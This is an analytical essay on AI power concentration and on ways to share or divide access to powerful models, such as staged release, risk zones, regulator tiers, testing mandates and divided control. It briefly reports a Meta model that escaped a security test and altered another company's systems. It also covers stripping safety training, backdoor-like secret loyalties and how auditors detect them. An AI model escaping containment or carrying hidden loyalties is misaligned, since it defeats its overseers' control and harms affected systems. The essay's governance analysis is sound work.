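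Power is therefore easier to concentrate than to disperse again. While it is dispersed, many groups can try to concentrate it, and only one has to succeed. Once it is fully concentrated, only the people with the most to lose can disperse it. MacAskill has argued that a society may need to lock in a few institutions, such as protections for free speech and limits on any country's dominance, to prevent a worse lock-in later. Hanson replies that any body strong enough to enforce this could become the permanent power it was meant to prevent. His objection applies most strongly to a single world authority and less to constitutional limits that many separate courts and legislatures enforce, although those limits are also easier to break.

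The mechanisms differ greatly in how much evidence supports them and in who could still reverse them.

| Mechanism | Starting condition | Evidence so far | What could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institution that AI enforces | One group dominates the world and has AI that reliably keeps to its goals | A detailed theoretical argument, but nobody has such AI | Faulty AI, a split among the founders, unforeseen change |
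| Revenue that buys computing power | A large lead, with returns that rise with size | Spending is growing fast, but Anthropic's share on Vercel's gateway halved within a year | Investors who fund rivals, cheaper models, falling returns |
| Licensing rules | High fixed costs or a limited number of licences | Clear in older industries such as taxis, thin for AI | New laws, or technology outside the licensing system |
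| Switching costs | Systems that depend on one supplier's models | Low for many developers, higher for companies that retrain a model | A second supplier, data that customers can move |
| Capital replacing labour | Machines that can do nearly all work, and unequal ownership | Labour's share of US income is at a record low, but the decline began in 2001 | Taxes, wider ownership, scarce land or energy, tasks that still need people |
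| Published weights | Many copies in many countries | Nobody can recall the copies | Nothing for the files, but they become outdated and need chips |
| Balance between well-defended states | Defence stays much easier than attack | Past advantages for defenders were temporary | New weapons, or a much faster-growing state |
| Competition that hands decisions to AI | Rivals gain by removing human judgement | A plausible mechanism, with little direct evidence of lasting loss of control | Rules that bind all competitors, while skilled people remain |
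| One family of open models | Few developers release strong models | Leadership has changed within about a year | New releases, or users who keep several models in use |

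## What lies between closed control and full release?

Several proposals would let more people use or examine a powerful model without immediately publishing its weights, or divide control over a model that stays closed. They differ in who decides on access, who gains the capability, what happens if the decision-maker abuses that position, and whether anyone can undo the step.

A hypothetical American company has trained a model that finds software flaws better than any earlier model. If nobody intervened, the company would decide for itself who could use the model, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

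### A head start for defenders

The simplest compromise is to publish the weights late. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks, during which only selected security partners had access, Axios reported. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* adds that Z.ai listed 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, including parts of Linux. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly delaying weights for safety reasons. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai released the model under the permissive MIT licence after the delay, and contrasts this with the lasting registration rules OpenAI and Anthropic apply to their best hacking models.

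Two weeks is not long to repair software. According to a summary of Z.ai's announcement on baeke.info (2026), 53 of the flaws were public and 2,383 were still under embargo, which usually means that no repair is available yet. If programmers fixed half of the remaining flaws every month, about 1,700 of the 2,383 would still be open after two weeks, but only 37 after six months. The pace is invented, but the example shows that a delay should depend on how many flaws programmers have fixed, not on a date chosen in advance.

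In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Thinking Machines, an American developer of open-weight models, proposes widening access in stages. Vetted defenders first use the model through the developer's service and then fine-tune it there. Safety researchers study its internal workings, the public gets monitored access, and the weights are released last, if at all. Hosted fine-tuning provides many of the benefits of openness while the developer keeps control of the weights. Thinking Machines sells hosted fine-tuning, so it would profit if others adopted the idea.

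The company admits that it has not settled what evidence would justify moving a model from one stage to the next, or how to measure whether society is ready. That leaves it a lot of discretion. It could describe a commercial delay as a safety measure, or release a model early to get ahead of a rival, and outsiders would struggle to tell.

Thinking Machines tested its own model, Inkling, by retraining it to comply with harmful requests and by giving four outside organisations early access. It concluded that Inkling added little to the risk from open models already available. It could make that comparison because Inkling was not at the frontier. The imaginary flaw-finder is better than every other model, so its developer would have no comparable model to test it against.

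### Zones and tiers

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), published by Concordia AI and Z.ai in November 2026, sets out fuller rules for such decisions. It divides the work into six stages: identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysing the model, evaluating the result, reducing the risk, and governing the model afterwards. The evaluation places the model in a green, yellow or red zone. Under the framework, a developer can publish a green model in full. It should release a yellow one in stages, to vetted users, or only as a hosted service, and suspend the release of a red one.

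The thresholds depend on where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could withstand the harm. A model crosses a threshold when the risk from the first three factors exceeds what society could withstand. The same model could therefore be too dangerous this year and acceptable next year, once hospitals and power companies have repaired their systems.

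Tse and colleagues also want developers to attack their own models before release by retraining them for harmful purposes and editing their weights, then to assess the most dangerous version a well-funded attacker could produce. There is good reason to be this strict. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites researchers who removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2 with 70 billion weights for less than $200. Models trained to forget dangerous knowledge have regained it after further training on as few as ten unrelated examples.

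The framework has no formula for combining its four factors, so two careful developers could put the same model in different zones. Developers also classify their own models, and Z.ai helped write the rules for a business in which it competes. Tse and colleagues count the spread of power among the benefits of openness and tell developers to weigh benefits against risks, but the zones depend only on risk. If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, hosting sites and defenders would have to limit the damage.

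*MAIAM* would give the decision to a regulator or a national safety institute. Anyone could anonymously download models meant for learning. More capable research models would go to registered users, and frontier models only to vetted organisations whose use the provider records. The regulator would assess a model's capability, autonomy, field of operation, purpose and safety record. It would then put the model in the strictest tier that any of these indicates, so the company could not get the flaw-finder into the lowest tier by calling it a teaching tool.

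Özcan and colleagues suggest letting approved researchers download restricted models, much as UK Biobank gives vetted scientists access to health data. Others could use the models in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps the weights out of their hands. Approved downloads are riskier because one leak makes the weights public for good, as happened with Meta's first Llama model.

A regulator that controls the list of users can also abuse it, by shutting out critics of the government or foreign competitors. The United States already has something like this list. On 26 June 2026 the Commerce Department let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 institutions named in an annex to the department's letter, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). European officials complained about their new dependence on decisions in Washington.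 Published criteria and a right of appeal to a court would reduce the risk of abuse, at least for organisations in the regulator's own country. Özcan and colleagues accept that models may eventually become too capable for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without them.

### Testing open and closed models alike

In August 2026 the White House told American developers that its voluntary testing programme would not cover open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. For safety, open-weight models need testing before release more than closed ones do, because a developer can correct a closed model after release but not an open one. The decision also went against Amodei's call for mandatory tests of both open and closed models. In 2024, NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, had advised the government to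 define which models need testing before anyone publishes their weights.

An article in Tech Policy Press cites Meta, whose closed Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet and altered another company's systems during a security test. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and the article argues that openness is no reason to test that version less. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* counters that such incidents call for better containment by the developers who run the tests, and that Washington should not become "the national software-release office". Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said any regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours of its adoption.

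These objections are reasonable for a rule that covers the thousands of modified models people upload, but much weaker for one that covers only frontier models, because there are few of them to test. If the law names a testing agency and lets it choose the methods, the tests can change as often as the models do.

Designs for mandatory testing differ most in whether the tester can block a release. *Check Before Launch*, from the American think tank Third Way, calls for an independent review of whether a model is safe to release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a weaker design, in which the US government's testing centre could not block a release. Developers could go ahead if the centre missed a deadline, so they would benefit whenever it had too few staff. The institute therefore treats legal liability for severe harm as the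 backstop. Liability gives a company a reason to be careful, but a court award would not recall the weights of the flaw-finding model.

A tester with a veto needs independence from both industry and politicians. The existing centre works through voluntary agreements and describes itself as industry's main contact in government, according to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill with one Democratic and one Republican sponsor, would require safety reports and create an emergency power to shut models down. In *AI #179 Part 2*, a first reading of the bill published in July 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that an official appointed by the commerce secretary would enforce it, and he worries that this official might do nothing. After the government's treatment of Anthropic, it is just as easy to imagine an official who acts mainly against companies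 that have criticised the president.

### Legal protection in exchange for weights

AI developers say that antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude, discourages them from cooperating on security. Just Security quotes a 2024 analysis which predicted that, without clearer guidance, cautious company lawyers would allow little contact between ordinary employees at different companies. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer for the Manhattan Institute, proposes giving companies legal protection when they cooperate on safety, as well as protection against theft and distillation. In return, companies would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation.

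This exchange is attractive because it makes release an obligation. Executives could no longer stop publishing as soon as a model became valuable, and businesses could plan around the next release. But the published model would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese models, safe enough to release, and no threat to its developer's intellectual property. Gupta, Fuller and Speer concede that the range of models meeting all three conditions may be narrow. The flaw-finder would probably fall outside that range for some time, and the public would get an older or weaker model.

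The exchange could also strengthen the leading companies. They would gain permission to work together, and if they stopped distillation, they would remove one of the main ways others catch up. More businesses would have good models, but the leaders' advantage would grow. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on how soon the schedule requires a release and how much weaker the published model may be.

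*Position: Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small “Analog” Models* (2025) argues that each frontier developer should be required to publish a small model that resembles its large one, because safety methods developed on small models often work on large ones too. Outsiders would learn more about how frontier systems work but gain hardly any of the flaw-finding model's ability.

### Dividing control over a closed model

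Forethought wants to share some dangerous capabilities without making them public. In its coup report, it warns most strongly against leaving such a capability with a single person or institution. It proposes that the operators of critical systems get powerful cyber tools first and that several parties monitor them, since someone hired to repair flaws could leave a few in place to exploit later. Tools for political strategy should usually go to the public, or at least to all political parties. Tools for designing weapons should stay restricted, with several government bodies overseeing them.

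The report also proposes rules for AI systems. The systems should follow the law and refuse to help anyone get around a developer's security or insert a secret loyalty. No individual should command enough military AI to stage a coup. A chief executive could get around these rules by quietly using a version of the model without them, so Forethought wants security that holds against the most senior insiders, including logs of internal use and approval by more than one person.

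Auditors checking a model for secret loyalties need access to its internal workings, its training data, and the code with its history of changes, because they may find nothing wrong if they only ask the model questions. Developers should also record a digital fingerprint of the weights right after training and store copies in several places so that they can detect later tampering. Different teams should control different stages of training, and several people should review the code, to make it harder to insert a secret loyalty.

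In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators who are present every day could notice changes that an occasional audit would miss. Their value depends on whether they can see how the company trains and uses its internal models, and whether they can warn the public without its permission. The company can also remove them unless a law or contract prevents it. The White House accord, signed later that month, calls only for an outside auditor who reports to the company's own board.

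Forethought's advice to buy military AI from several suppliers makes it less likely that all of an army's systems are compromised, but more likely that some are. Suppose each supplier has an independent 5% chance of having sold systems with a secret loyalty. With one supplier, there is a 5% chance that all the army's systems are compromised. With four, that chance falls to less than one in 100,000, but the chance that at least one supplier's systems are compromised rises to 19%. Using several suppliers therefore helps only if the uncompromised systems can stop the compromised ones in time. The risks also may not be independent if suppliers used the same teacher model to train theirs.

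Forethought acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections. It considers contracts that bind both sides more promising, because neither side can cancel them alone. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that such a contract does little to protect a company that has no technical means of enforcing it.

### Public money

Konwinski proposes a research commons that would give scientists from many institutions enough computing power to work at the frontier. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for it. The AI Now Institute published a similar argument for public computing power, on the condition that publicly funded projects use open licences and accept public oversight. It also calls for much stronger antitrust enforcement.

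Konwinski names no budget and concedes that a commons would not match the budgets of the largest developers. The gap is very large. In 2023 a US government task force proposed a national research computing service that would cost $2.6 billion over six years. OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, or about $2.6 billion every 19 days. The European Commission's 2025 plan for a €20 billion fund to build very large AI data centres comes closer, but the money has to cover several sites over several years.

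A commons could be useful without matching the leading developers. Chinese developers have stayed within months of them with roughly a tenth of the computing power, though distillation may have helped. A tenth of OpenAI's planned spending is $5 billion a year, which is a lot for a research programme, but a large state could afford it. That would pay for an independent source of strong models, but not for enough machines to serve everyone who wanted to use the models. A government that funds a commons can also cut its funding or interfere with its research, so the commons would need long-term money from more than one source.

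### The options side by side

| Option | Who decides on access | Who gains capability | If the decider abuses the position | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed release | The developer | Chosen defenders, then everyone | Criticism and competition, but no appeal | Only until the weights are public |
| Lifecycle zones | The developer, using published criteria | Everyone, vetted users or nobody, depending on the zone | Outsiders can point to the criteria but cannot overrule it | Only until the weights are public |
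| Tiers run by a regulator | A public body | More users for weaker models | Courts and legislatures, if they are independent | Yes for hosted models, no for downloads |
| Mandatory testing | The developer, within limits set by the tester | Whoever the developer then serves | Courts, or nobody if the tester cannot refuse | Yes for closed models, no for open ones |
| Antitrust exchange | Congress sets the duty, and evaluators clear each model | Everyone, though probably with a weaker model | A company could lose its legal protection | Congress can end the protection but not recall weights |
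| Divided control | Several institutions | Those institutions and selected defenders | The others can refuse or raise the alarm | Yes, and a leader may try to |
| Research commons | Its governing body and funders | Researchers, and everyone if it publishes | Members can leave and funders can withdraw | Yes, except for published weights |

For the flaw-finder, the answers also change over time. The next table covers a case in which the model is too dangerous to publish at first and defenders gradually repair their systems.

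| Option | First day | After six months | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company decides alone | Its staff and chosen partners | Paying customers, with safeguards | Customers, if it still offers the model |
| Delayed release | Chosen defenders | Anyone with the hardware, if enough repairs are in place | Anyone with the hardware |
| Lifecycle zones | Vetted security partners, or nobody outside in the red zone | More vetted users, through a hosted service | Anyone, if the model has moved to the green zone |
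| Tiers run by a regulator | Organisations on the regulator's list | A longer list | Registered researchers, if the regulator lowers the tier |
| Mandatory testing | The company and the testers | Customers, if the model passes | Customers, or anyone if the company publishes it |
| Antitrust exchange | The company and its partners | Customers | Anyone, but perhaps only a weaker version |
| Divided control | Auditors, public bodies and operators of critical systems | Many more defenders, under supervision | The public, if the remaining risk is low |
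| Research commons | Nobody, unless the company shares the model | Researchers, if the commons catches up as fast as Chinese developers have | Anyone, if the commons publishes its own model |

The table describes access to this one model, or to the commons' equivalent. If the recent lag holds, another developer may publish a similarly capable model four to seven months later, whichever arrangement the first company accepted. A rule that bound only American developers would then mostly affect the first half-year. After two years, access to the original model would hardly affect the balance of power, because the leaders would have much better ones. An arrangement meant to limit their power therefore has to apply to each new model, including those a company uses only internally.

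Small organisations do badly in the first column under every option. A rural hospital is unlikely to be among the first trusted partners, although attackers can reach it as easily as they can reach a bank. A public service could run the flaw-finder on the systems of small organisations and send them only the repairs. The hospital would get most of the protection without holding the model, so a thief who stole its passwords would not get the model.
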